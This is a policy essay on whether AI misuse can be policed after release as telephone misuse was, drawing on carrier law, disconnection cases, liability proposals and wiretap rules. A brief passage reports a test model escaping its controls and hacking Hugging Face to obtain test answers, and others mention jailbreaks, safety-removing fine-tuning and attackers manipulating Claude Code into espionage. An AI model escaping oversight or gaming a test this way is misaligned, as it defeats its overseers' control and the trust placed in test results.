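# Can misuse of general-purpose AI be policed after release, as telephone misuse was?

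## The argument from the telephone, and how the two technologies differ

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People can use the same model to draft a contract, understand a chemistry problem or debug a program, but also to commit fraud, harass others or break into computers. Governments and companies can try to prevent such misuse beforehand by testing models and restricting who gets them, or they can leave the technology open and rely on policing after release, which means finding, stopping and punishing misuse once models are in wide use.

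People who favour leaving AI open often argue that its misuse should be handled as telephone misuse was. American law came to treat telephone companies as common carriers, which must serve all lawful customers on fair terms and carry their messages without choosing among them. Some callers used the network to swindle, threaten and plan crimes, and the companies and the police dealt with them afterwards.

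### The case for leaving the tool alone

A general tool has no fixed use. Its maker cannot tell which of its millions of users means harm, and cannot remove the harmful uses without losing lawful ones, because the same knowledge often serves both. A person who commits fraud chose to do it, and fraud is already a crime, so the law should punish that person and not restrict the tool.

In a 2023 Bloomberg column, which he quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and economic liability*, the economist Tyler Cowen imagines a bank robbery that the robbers organise by email and text message. Nobody would hold the email provider or the phone manufacturer responsible. Neither is the "lowest-cost avoider", the party who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and liability would discourage a useful product. Cowen adds that American courts cannot always tell which information is harmful enough to penalise,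 and that full liability for everything a language model produces would probably bankrupt its provider. But he allows that if a simple fix would stop models from generating some kinds of harmful information, partial liability might make sense as a way to get companies to adopt it. His conclusion therefore depends on how much it costs the company to prevent the harm, which can change.

In 2024 two prominent AI developers made a related case against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety assessments and a shutdown capability for large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Jeremy Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, whose creator cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. Howard wanted the state to regulate uses in risky fields such as health care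 and criminal justice, and warned that if developers were liable for general tools, only big companies with legal teams could make them. Andrew Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, used the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that making motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use might stop some bombs, but would also stop the production of blenders and dialysis machines.

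Some opponents overstated what the bill would do. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* replied that the crime was perjury, which a person commits in California only by stating as true something they know is false.

Ng is right that nobody can build a motor, or a model, that is incapable of harm. But it does not follow that the maker can do nothing to reduce the harm, or that the only options are no liability and liability for every misuse. Liability for negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of applying this standard to the companies that develop and release such models.

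Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a more careful scholarly version of this argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They point out that a hiring decision, a children's story and computer code raise quite different worries even when one model produces all of them. These uses have only technical features in common, such as the model's size or the computing power behind it, and those features are poor proxies for harm. They would have regulators focus on uses and impacts instead. Regulators would also look at the whole chain through which a harm passes and strengthen the constraints along it, which involves much more than prosecuting users.

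In *LLMs should be common carriers*, Panagiotis Vryonis (blogging as vrypan, 2026) calls the telephone network the closest historical analogy to large language models. Telephone companies could charge for access but could not decide who made lawful calls or what services others built on the network. Vryonis would let AI companies charge whatever the market will bear, and let paying customers use the results for "any lawful purpose". Vryonis is mainly concerned with competition, in particular the freedom to train a rival model on outputs one has paid for. Vryonis addresses misuse only through the word "lawful", and does not discuss who would find the unlawful uses.

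A duty to serve everyone also does not rule out checks before release. In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Ramzanali (2026) recommended both that Congress consider telephone-style non-discrimination rules for AI providers and that the government require testing of models before deployment.

Parts of the argument appear in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asks Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. States could still hold developers and users to general laws, such as those against fraud. The Supreme Court has reasoned similarly about older services. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the Islamic State use their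 platforms. The justices held unanimously that creating such platforms was no more culpable than creating email or cell phones. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, they held that an internet provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement.

Neither case concerned AI. In *Taamneh*, the Court relied heavily on the companies' passivity, because they did little or no screening and transmitted what other people had written. It is harder to describe a company as passive when its model writes the answer.

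### Who supplies the words

After a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders applied an old legal distinction between carriers and publishers to AI in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). A phone company is a carrier. It transmits whatever the customer says, even talk of a crime, without knowing the content or being liable for it. A newspaper is a publisher, which decides what to print and is liable if the result is defamatory. They argue that rewriting other people's words in an AI summary involves editorial discretion, so the company should take responsibility for the summary as a newspaper would for what it prints.

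Their examples are errors rather than misuse. In one, Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later rescinded. That customer did nothing wrong, whereas someone who asks a model for a convincing fake invoice supplies the criminal purpose and gets what they wanted. Responsibility is then hard to divide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* notes that the user starts the exchange but does not control the output, that the developer builds the model but does not write the particular response, and that the model is not a legal person. The White House's phrase "a third party's unlawful conduct" is easy to apply to a telephone call but much harder to apply to this kind of exchange.

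The contrast between carrier and publisher weakens Cowen's comparison at one point, though it does not show that providers should be liable for their users' crimes. The email provider gave the robbers only a channel, but a model can produce the forged letter or the working code, so the company providing it may be able to prevent some harms that an email provider could not.

### How a long-distance call went through

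When a caller in the United States dialled a number in the 1950s, the digits went down a pair of wires to the local exchange, the switching office that served the caller's line. The exchange could connect a local call itself. Cisco explains in its account of telephone signalling that a distant call had to pass through one or more further switches.

To connect a call to another exchange, the caller's exchange needed a free trunk, a line between exchanges, and a way to tell the far end what to do. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) described the method the Bell System preferred for nationwide dialling, which sent control signals along the same path as the voice. A steady tone, at 2,600 cycles per second in the newer version, meant the trunk was idle. To claim the trunk, the exchange removed the tone, which released relays at the other end. It then sent the number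 as pulses of that tone or, faster, as a sequence of two-frequency tones. These two-frequency tones were within the range of normal speech, according to Telephone World's *Telephone Signaling System Technologies*. The last exchange rang the called telephone. When someone answered, the tone coming back towards the caller stopped as well. When the parties hung up, the tones returned and the trunk was free again.

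This method let the Bell System signal over any line good enough for conversation. But sounds in the conversation could also trigger false commands, and Weaver and Newell devoted much of their paper to that problem. In one series of observations they counted 69 false signals, including 48 from speech and two from an adult whistling. Those signals were accidental, but later users imitated the tones on purpose, with a device called the blue box, to make free long-distance calls.

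A separate machine recorded the billing data. From 1948, according to Exploding the Phone's *Extra Goodies*, AT&T installed recorders, one for every hundred trunks, that punched this data into a roll of paper tape three inches wide. The first entry for a call gave the start time, the calling number, the called number and the trunk. Later entries marked the answer and the end. Together these entries formed a call record, which held data about the call but not what was said. The company knew which line had called which and for how long, and it could connect the call and send the bill without knowing the content of the conversation.

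### How a hosted model answers a request

A hosted model runs on the computers of its provider, the company that operates it. A user usually signs in to an account with the provider, or uses an application whose maker has one. Each prompt the user types is sent to the provider's data centre.

The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are fixed by training. Wang and colleagues describe the basic training task as filling in words that the developers have removed from ordinary text. By doing this, the model develops an internal representation of language that is useful for many tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. To answer a prompt, a typical chatbot calculates which words or fragments of words are likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The provider may also run classifiers, which are programs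 that label requests or answers as harmful or harmless, before the user receives a response.

The provider can then keep a log of the exchange. Unlike a call record, this log can contain the conversation itself. Retention practices differ, but the stores can be very large. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) notes that a New York judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million user logs in a copyright suit.

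The telephone company connected two people and had to do something extra to listen to them. With AI, the provider's own machine is the other party to the exchange, so it cannot produce an answer without processing the user's words. That leaves open whether the provider's staff or software should examine those words for signs of crime.

Providers can also cut people off. Anthropic withdrew the coding startup Windsurf's access to its models after reports that OpenAI might buy the startup. *AI Neutrality* (2026) adds that Anthropic curtailed xAI's use of its models through the coding tool Cursor. These were commercial decisions unrelated to misuse, but the Cursor case shows that a provider can sometimes block a user who reaches its models through another company's account. As an example of action against misuse, Ramzanali cites Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that it had disrupted a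 Chinese state-linked group. The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into automating most of an espionage campaign against 30 targets. The campaign was already under way when Anthropic stopped it, which is about what one should expect of policing after release.

### When anyone can download the weights

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run on a computer of their choosing. The calculation is the same as before, but the user needs no account with the developer, who receives neither the prompt nor the answer. Small models can run without a data centre. The linguist Styler, who encourages people to try them, says they do some tasks surprisingly well on consumer hardware, though they are weaker at recalling facts.

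The user can also alter the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples. Wang and colleagues note that a person can do this without knowing how the developers built the model, and without those developers knowing. Ng, who defends open models, conceded in 2024 that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training. Ng also observed that users can bypass the safeguards of hosted models with prompts known as jailbreaks. But a provider that discovers a jailbreak can block the user's account and change the model for everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot withdraw the old one.

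The technologies that proponents tend to group together in these analogies differ in whether they need an operator. A word processor or an electric motor works just as well if its maker goes out of business, so Howard's and Ng's comparisons suit open-weight models. A telephone is much closer to a hosted model, because it is useless without a network, and somebody has to run that network, keep its records and connect each call. Anyone who cites the history of the telephone in favour of open weights is applying evidence from a system with an operator to one that has none.

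### The work of policing

For the law to pursue misusers, somebody has to notice the misuse, identify the person responsible, stop them and punish them. The argument from the telephone is mostly about punishment, but a prosecutor cannot charge anyone until the first two steps are done. The difficulty is easy to miss in Cowen's example of a bank robbery, because a bank knows at once that it has been robbed and the robbers have to turn up in person. Someone who uses a model to write fraudulent messages can do so without entering the victim's country.

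| Job | Telephone call | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing misuse | Call records; complaints from people who receive calls | Usage data; the text of requests and answers | Effects outside the user's computer |
| Identifying the person | The subscriber to the calling line | The account holder, whose name the provider may not have checked | No account with the developer |
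| Stopping them | The company disconnects the line | The provider refuses the request or closes the account | The developer cannot recall the copy; police can seize the computer |
| Punishing them | Courts, under general law | Courts, under general law | Courts, under general law |

All of this assumes that a person meant to do wrong, and with AI there may be no such person. Ramzanali describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 in which a model with deliberately reduced safeguards escaped its controls. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Telephones don't act on their own, so their history offers little guidance on such cases.

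The history of telephone misuse can teach us a lot about policing deliberate misuse of AI, provided we check whether each method that companies and police used worked for telephones, and whether what it relied on exists for AI. A method that failed against telephone crime gives little reason for confidence about AI, even if a provider could easily copy it. Methods that succeeded because every call crossed a company's equipment may work as well or better for hosted models, but not at all for models that people run on their own laptops.

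## The duty to serve everyone, and cutting off a customer on notice

An American telephone company could not choose its customers. The Communications Act of 1934 requires every interstate carrier to provide service "upon reasonable request". That duty is in section 201 of the US Code's *Common Carrier Regulation*, and section 202 bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in charges or service. A customer wrongly refused service can recover full damages and a lawyer's fee. A carrier that knowingly discriminates also owes the government $6,000 for each offence and $300 for each day the offence continues.

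But the duty did not cover unlawful use. Each carrier had to file a tariff, a public schedule of its charges and conditions, and courts treated a filed tariff as law, not merely as a contract. Under their tariffs, Western Union, AT&T and the Bell companies would not serve a customer if a law enforcement agency told them the customer was using the service, or would use it, to break the law. They could also refuse service based on other evidence. Courts had accepted such refusals for decades. In *Godwin v. Carolina Telephone and Telegraph Co.* (1904), for example, North Carolina's highest court would not make a company install a telephone in a brothel.

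Carriers did not choose callers' words, so they were generally not liable for them. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), a subscriber used leased equipment to play recorded attacks on Anderson to anyone who dialled in. Anderson complained, but the company left the equipment connected. New York's highest court still held that the company had not published the recordings.

A carrier therefore risked more by wrongly refusing a customer than by serving one who committed crimes. It had little reason to look for misuse that didn't cost it money, so the police usually had to act first.

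### Bookmakers and the written notice

Bookmakers took illegal bets by telephone, and they needed each race result quickly so that customers could bet on the next race. The US Congress at first considered punishing telephone companies that knowingly supplied lines for gambling. The final statute, *Public Law 87-216* (1961), instead punished the bookmakers and required the companies to disconnect a line when the police asked.

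Section 1084(d) of the federal criminal code sets out the procedure. A federal, state or local law enforcement agency notifies the carrier in writing that someone is using a line, or will use it, to send or receive gambling information illegally. The agency needs neither a judge's approval nor a conviction to send the notice. The carrier must then warn the subscriber and, after a reasonable time, disconnect the line. It owes no damages for complying. A subscriber who objects can ask a court to stop the disconnection or restore the service.

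The main test of the procedure was *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1963), in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Since 1956 Telephone News System had played recorded horse-racing information to anyone who dialled its Chicago number. On 25 April 1962 the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division wrote to Illinois Bell that the customer's lines were carrying gambling information in violation of federal law, and suggested giving five days' notice. Two days later Illinois Bell told Telephone News that it intended to disconnect the lines on 5 May. Telephone News sued on 4 May, and a judge ordered Illinois Bell to leave the service on while the case continued.

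The court upheld the statute. It reasoned that disconnection was a way to prevent further gambling and not a punishment, so the customer had no right to the protections of a criminal trial. But once the customer had filed a complaint, the telephone company or the government had to show that illegal use was more likely than not. The main evidence, which the government obtained only after the suit began, was testimony from a professional gambler who admitted calling the number. The government failed to prove the violation of federal law alleged in its letter, but it did prove a violation of Illinois law, which the court held was sufficient. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1964.

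Telephone News took no bets, but it lost its lines because bookmakers relied on its recordings and the court found no evidence that anyone used them lawfully. So the law did not always leave the tool alone and pursue only the people who misused it. The same reasoning might justify cutting off a service that runs on an AI model and exists to help criminals, but it would not justify cutting off the model, which has millions of lawful users.

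Judge Hubert Will agreed with the result but called the case "exceedingly troublesome". An Illinois criminal court could have fined Telephone News at most $500 for a first offence. Disconnection would close the business, which Will compared to the death penalty. The government could obtain disconnection without a jury and on weaker proof than a criminal court requires.

A customer could also delay disconnection for years by contesting it. *Tollin v. Diamond State Telephone Co* (1968), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Delaware, recounts how this happened with Delaware Sports Service, a racing-results business. Delaware's attorney general first told the telephone company to cut off the business in October 1959. A state court then struck down the Delaware statute on which that notice was based. The telephone company sent a new warning under other laws, but agreed to wait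 while the customer argued its case before the state utility commission. Appeals and a separate federal suit followed, and the telephone company disconnected the line on 30 November 1966, after a fourth notice. The owners sued for damages and lost, because section 1084(d) protected the telephone company.

Disconnection under a tariff could be much faster. In 1968 the Philadelphia district attorney's office found evidence in John and Shirley Palermo's home that John was using the telephone for illegal gambling. It informed Bell of Pennsylvania, which cut off the couple's service without a hearing. In *Palermo v. Bell Tel. Co. of Pennsylvania* (1969), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected their claim under sections 201 and 202. The Palermos had conceded that the company's conduct and its tariff were reasonable, apparently to avoid taking their complaint to a utility commission.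 That concession left them without a case, so the court did not decide whether a tariff should provide for a hearing before disconnection.

These cases show that the police could get a customer's telephone line cut off. This was quick if the customer could contest the cutoff only after losing service, and slow otherwise. Nobody in them measured whether illegal betting declined or how many bookmakers got another telephone.

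### When the telephone company disliked a lawful message

Carriers faced a different problem in the 1980s, when many people wanted speech that was mostly lawful kept off the network. Businesses sold recorded sexual messages, known as dial-a-porn, through special numbers, and the telephone company billed the callers. In Arizona a prosecutor threatened to charge Mountain Bell under a state law against distributing sexual material to minors. Mountain Bell cut off one supplier, Carlin Communications, and then decided to keep all adult entertainment off its recorded-message service.

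In *Carlin Communications v. Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph Co.* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the disconnection violated Carlin's right to free speech, because the prosecutor's threat had made it an act of the state. But the court found that the company was free to adopt the later policy, which was its own business decision. The judges thought a service playing one recording to thousands of callers was more like a small radio station than an ordinary telephone line.

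In 1988, Congress passed its own ban on commercial telephone messages that were obscene or merely indecent. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on obscene messages, which the First Amendment does not protect, and struck down the ban on indecent ones. The government could keep children away from indecent recordings, but only by narrower means than banning them for adults too. The Federal Communications Commission had already approved some, including access codes and payment by credit card.

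The First Amendment thus restrained the government much more than it restrained the company, and the same is true of AI. A provider may refuse to write sexual stories because it dislikes them, but a law that forbade such stories for everyone would have to pass the test in *Sable*. If an official used threats to make the provider close a lawful user's account, the user could cite *Carlin*.

### An AI provider can simply refuse

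No general American law obliges an AI company to accept a customer. Providers write their own usage rules, which can forbid lawful activities as well as crimes. Their terms commonly let them suspend an account as soon as they believe a user has broken those rules, without waiting for a letter from the police or proving anything in court. Laws against discrimination and monopoly set some limits, and a large business customer may negotiate a contract with stronger protections. An ordinary user who loses an account can usually only appeal to the company that closed it.

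Judge Will's worry about punishment without a trial is weaker for AI in one respect. Someone banned by one AI provider can usually go to another, whereas a Chicago business in 1962 could not get a telephone line from a rival of Illinois Bell. The worry is stronger for a business that depends on one company's model, as Windsurf did when Anthropic withdrew its access for commercial reasons.

Proposals to make AI providers common carriers respond to that kind of power. The history of the telephone suggests that providers could still ban criminals under such rules. Telephone carriers' tariffs prohibited unlawful use, courts enforced those clauses, and AI providers could write similar ones.

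Carriage law could take away an AI provider's power to refuse people who have not broken any law. Someone who asks how to make a pathogen more contagious may be a student, a vaccine researcher or a would-be murderer, and asking is not in itself a crime. A provider can refuse all three today. If it had to serve every lawful purpose, as Vryonis proposes, it could refuse only with evidence of a crime or under a legal exception for dangerous requests, and it could owe damages for a wrong refusal. Section 202 forbids only unjust discrimination, so a safety rule that applied equally to every user might be allowed. But AI companies would have to defend their rules one by one before a regulator or a judge, and many would probably refuse fewer requests.

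Legislators could avoid this by writing the exception into the statute, or by limiting the duty to fair treatment of business customers. In its framework, as quoted by Fox News, the White House asks that states not burden people's use of AI for activity "that would be lawful if performed without AI". That would restrain state governments but leave providers as free as before to turn customers away.

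### The customer who opens another account

Disconnection works best against someone who needs to stay in one place. Telephone News System's customers knew its number, and its equipment was at a known address in Chicago. Everyone in the case agreed that losing the lines would end the business.

A person who uses a chatbot to write scam messages has no phone number to lose when the provider closes their account. They can save the answers they already have and open an account under another name, move to another provider, or download an open-weight model. Closing the account therefore achieves little unless the provider can recognise the same person coming back. Advance warning would make matters worse, because a person can write a great many scam messages in five days, and a delay like the one in Delaware would outlast several generations of models. Immediate suspension followed by a prompt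 review would suit AI better and would give users a fairer hearing than many get now.

Cutting off an account could do more against a business built on someone else's model, such as a website that sells fake nude pictures or ready-made phishing emails. Such a website has to advertise, keep its paying customers and send many requests through its own account with the provider. It is much more like Telephone News System than like a lone swindler. Losing the account would interrupt its income, although it could rebuild the service on another hosted model or on open weights.

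### Who pays when a user does harm

The Illinois court had a practical reason for protecting telephone companies from damages when they complied with a police notice. It thought Congress could make the police responsible for preventing illegal use, because the companies were "less well equipped to investigate and discover" it. An AI provider is often better equipped than the police, because it has its users' requests on its own computers. American courts and legislatures are now working out whether AI providers should therefore pay when a user harms somebody.

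In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Negligence covers injuries that a careless company could have foreseen. Ramakrishnan opposes a general rule of strict liability for misuse, under which a developer would pay however careful it had been. For example, a model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet and steals the money. The same lessons help many honest people, and a developer that had to pay for every such theft might stop offering them. But he calls it "indefensible" to hold that developers never owe anything for enabling misuse. How much they owe between these extremes is unsettled.

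A developer's liability depends largely on whether it could have foreseen the misuse. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung imagine a company that releases a model without properly checking how people might misuse it or adding effective safeguards. A criminal then uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage, and could not have built it otherwise. The company is plausibly liable, and its public warnings about misuse would make it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. But courts have sometimes protected gun makers even when the makers could foresee the crime. States differ on this, so they may also differ on AI. Many victims will never sue. Someone whose bank password a thief stole with a model's help, for example, may not find out that AI was involved.

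The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants a firmer rule. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template for state legislatures published in July 2026, would treat the most powerful models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider how well the developer had monitored its use, controlled access to it and protected its safeguards against tampering. The developer could not use its terms of service to avoid liability. It would also have to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and if it failed to produce them, the court could assume they would have hurt its case.

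Telephone companies were legally safe partly because they did not know what customers said. Under this bill, an AI developer would increase its legal risk by not looking for misuse. Ramakrishnan points out that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating dangers, since plaintiffs can use whatever they find. The record-keeping rule solves only part of this problem, because a company can keep every log and never study them, although the bill would also count poor testing against the developer.

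Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, draws the opposite lesson from the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI developers need similar protection. Intelligence plays a part in everything people do, so it is hard to name a misuse that a developer could not have foreseen, and a test based on foreseeability might have no limit. Ramakrishnan answers that judges can narrow the duty of care where it would reach too far, as they did when they ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences.

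Ball would make developers earn the protection. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to join one and submit to yearly audits. In return, people injured by a customer's misuse could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers might all choose the most lenient auditor, so Ball would let the government revoke a negligent auditor's licence. Every developer that auditor had certified would then lose its protection.

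Ball's proposal is the closest of these to the carrier's bargain, because the company gives something in return for its immunity. Telephone companies served everyone on regulated terms, whereas AI developers would provide evidence that they are careful, which is more useful against misuse than a duty to serve everyone.

### The lawsuits and bills so far

By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harm to consumers, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Thirty were new suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Many of the earlier AI cases concern harm to the user, which raises different questions from misuse. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for instance, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let the case go forward in 2025, but the companies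 agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, before an appeals court could set a precedent.

Other suits come closer to the telephone question. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Another complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for killing her husband and getting away with it (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

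Unlike a telephone company, OpenAI had the gunman's messages on its own systems. It is harder to say whether the company should have recognized from those messages, among the enormous number that ChatGPT receives, that he was dangerous.

Legislators have worked mostly on other questions. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. One new California statute stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. California and New York also require leading developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. A plaintiff could cite a breach of such rules as evidence of carelessness, but the rules do not directly settle who pays for a user's crime.

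The White House's proposal would settle the question in developers' favour, at least against state penalties. A federal law, Section 230, already forbids courts to treat an online platform as the publisher of what other people post. The law firm Proskauer notes that the proposal differs because it concerns other people's unlawful conduct, not their words. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares it to the statutory defences that protect gun manufacturers. But the proposal is still a request to Congress, and the privacy group EPIC points out that the White House has no power to dictate legislation.

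Illinois has considered a broader liability shield, which OpenAI supports. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the state senate sent the bill to a committee in February, and it was still there in April. The bill would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and met other conditions. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, gives the threshold as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Fortune (2026) that this amounted to "near total protection" in return for very little. A developer that was careless but not reckless could be immune from liability for harm that met the threshold, yet liable for harm that fell below it. Ball's paper includes a variant that does the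 opposite, protecting developers when the damage is below a set amount, such as $500 million, and reducing or removing the protection above it.

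## Who may listen: limits on telephone companies and content screening by AI providers

Telephone companies could probably have found many more criminals among their customers by listening to calls, and the Bell companies already had rooms equipped for it. But American law eventually allowed telephone companies to listen only to keep the service working and to protect their own property. They could look for customers who cheated on their phone bills, but not for customers planning a robbery. AI providers have far better tools for examining what customers say, and wiretap law restricts them much less.

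### The secrecy rule of 1934

Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 barred anyone who helped transmit a call from revealing what the callers said, or even that they had spoken. It made exceptions for disclosure to the recipient, to colleagues who needed the information for their work, and to a court or other lawful authority that demanded it.

The wording of section 605 mainly restricted disclosure. It prohibited intercepting a call *and* divulging it, so an employee who listened but told nobody did not clearly break it. According to Judge Gee's opinion in *United States v. Clegg* (1975), courts had also held before 1968 that a telephone company could monitor its own lines to protect its billing from fraud, and that section 605 did not protect illegally placed calls.

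### AT&T's listening rooms

In September 1966 a Senate subcommittee under Edward Long of Missouri questioned AT&T about how much it listened to calls. The testimony is in the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Invasions of Privacy (Telephone Systems)* (1967). Hubert Kertz, AT&T's vice president in charge of operations, said the Bell System had practiced "service observing" for more than 60 years. Employees in about 1,000 rooms across the country checked a random sample of calls for equipment faults and operators' mistakes. Long said they had listened to more than 39 million calls in 1965. Kertz put the number at about 36 million out of 120 billion, or three in every 10,000.

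Kertz objected to the word "listened". He said that on the vast majority of those calls, the observers heard only the steps that connected the call, not the conversation. But on operator-handled calls, observers had been able to hear customers talking to each other, so that they could check for noise and lost connections. AT&T ended that practice on 1 June 1966, three weeks after it sent managers an order marked "emergency handling required". Long suspected that his investigation explained the hurry. Kertz denied it and said the company had been working on the change since 1962.

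Long also worried about who else might use the rooms. He said he had information that federal agencies had monitored calls from the Boston rooms, but he offered no proof in that exchange. A lawyer for the company denied the allegation, but the company would not let Senate staff question the women who worked there unless a lawyer it paid was present.

The cost of staff would have kept AT&T from listening to every call even if the law had allowed it. Its staff observed about 100 calls a day from each of 1,000 rooms. At that rate, observing every call would have taken more than three million rooms, and AT&T had only 800,000 employees.

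AT&T also secretly monitored calls to catch toll fraud, the evasion of long-distance charges. Phil Lapsley wrote a history of the people who explored and cheated the telephone network. In the interview *Their only crime was curiosity*, he describes a programme called Greenstar and says that AT&T wiretapped "literally millions" of calls. The Congressional Research Service's *Legality of Telephone Company Monitoring for Anti-Fraud Purposes* (1973) examined whether companies could legally monitor private calls for fraud between 1964 and 1970.

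AT&T probably found little fraud for the number of calls it monitored. William Caming, a lawyer for AT&T, told the National Wiretap Commission in the mid-1970s that the company had been involved in "the thousand or so cases" of electronic toll fraud over the previous decade. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints his testimony. Some of those cases began with a tip, but even if Greenstar had led to all of them, AT&T would have monitored thousands of calls for each case.

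### The provider exception, clause by clause

In 1968, Congress replaced the old rules with a wiretap statute that made it a crime to intercept a call, whether or not the listener told anyone about it. The maximum penalty is now five years in prison. Section 2511(2)(a)(i) of the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* makes an exception for the companies that carry communications, in one long sentence with four parts.

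- **Who may intercept.** The exception covers switchboard operators and the officers, employees and agents of a provider whose facilities carry the communication. In 1968 this meant common carriers. It now includes providers of "electronic" communication services such as email, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* notes that one court applied it to an airline's reservation system.
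- **What they may do.** They may intercept, disclose or use the communication, but only in the normal course of their employment. An operator who listens to a neighbour's call out of curiosity commits a crime.
- **For what purpose.** The activity must be necessary to provide the service or to protect "the rights or property of the provider". The property has to be the provider's own, so a swindle that takes a customer's savings does not count.
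- **The limit on telephone companies.** A provider of *wire* communication service to the public may not use "service observing or random monitoring" except to check its equipment or the quality of its service. AT&T could therefore keep its observing rooms, but could not use them to search for criminals.

Congress gave providers more freedom with call records than with the calls themselves. A provider may record the fact that a call took place to protect itself, another provider or a user from "fraudulent, unlawful or abusive use". It may not listen to calls in order to protect its customers.

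The statute also allows a provider to disclose a conversation to the police if the provider obtained it inadvertently and it appears to concern a crime. A repairman who overheard a murder plot while testing a line could report it, but the company could not have its repairmen listen for such plots.

### The test in *Clegg*

In May 1972 a former employee of Michael Clegg, a Texas businessman, told Southwestern Bell that Clegg might be using a blue box to make free calls. Billy Hubbard, a security supervisor at the company, attached a device to Clegg's business and home lines. It printed the time and date of every outgoing call and detected blue-box signals. In about four months it found more than 200 illegal calls.

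The company charged only for completed calls, so Hubbard had to prove that the calls had gone through and who was making them. He recorded only the ringing and the opening greetings on 15 to 20 calls. Clegg's voice identified him as the caller. In September, federal agents with a search warrant caught Clegg using a blue box.

Clegg appealed against 13 convictions for wire fraud, arguing that Hubbard had gathered the evidence illegally. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in an opinion by Judge Gee. It held that a telephone company needed some reason to suspect a particular subscriber before monitoring the line, but not the stronger evidence police need for a search warrant. The tip was enough, even though the company had not checked the informant's reliability. Once the device had found illegal calls, the company could record the greetings and give the results to the police. The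 court did not decide whether the company could reveal a whole conversation.

Four months was acceptable largely because Hubbard had recorded so little, and because arresting Clegg early might have warned other blue-box users during a national investigation. In an earlier case, *Bubis v. United States* (1967), another appeals court held that a telephone company had acted unreasonably by taping a customer's calls in full for three months after it already had ample evidence.

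Even a few seconds of speech could be decisive in identifying a caller. Caming described a financier whose house had about 90 rooms, with people constantly coming and going. AT&T had indications that someone there was using a blue box, but needed a "very limited voice recording" to identify the caller.

The exception therefore worked reasonably well when a company already suspected a particular customer of cheating it, but it did not help the victims of other crimes, who had to notice the harm themselves and go to the police.

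### How an AI provider screens a conversation

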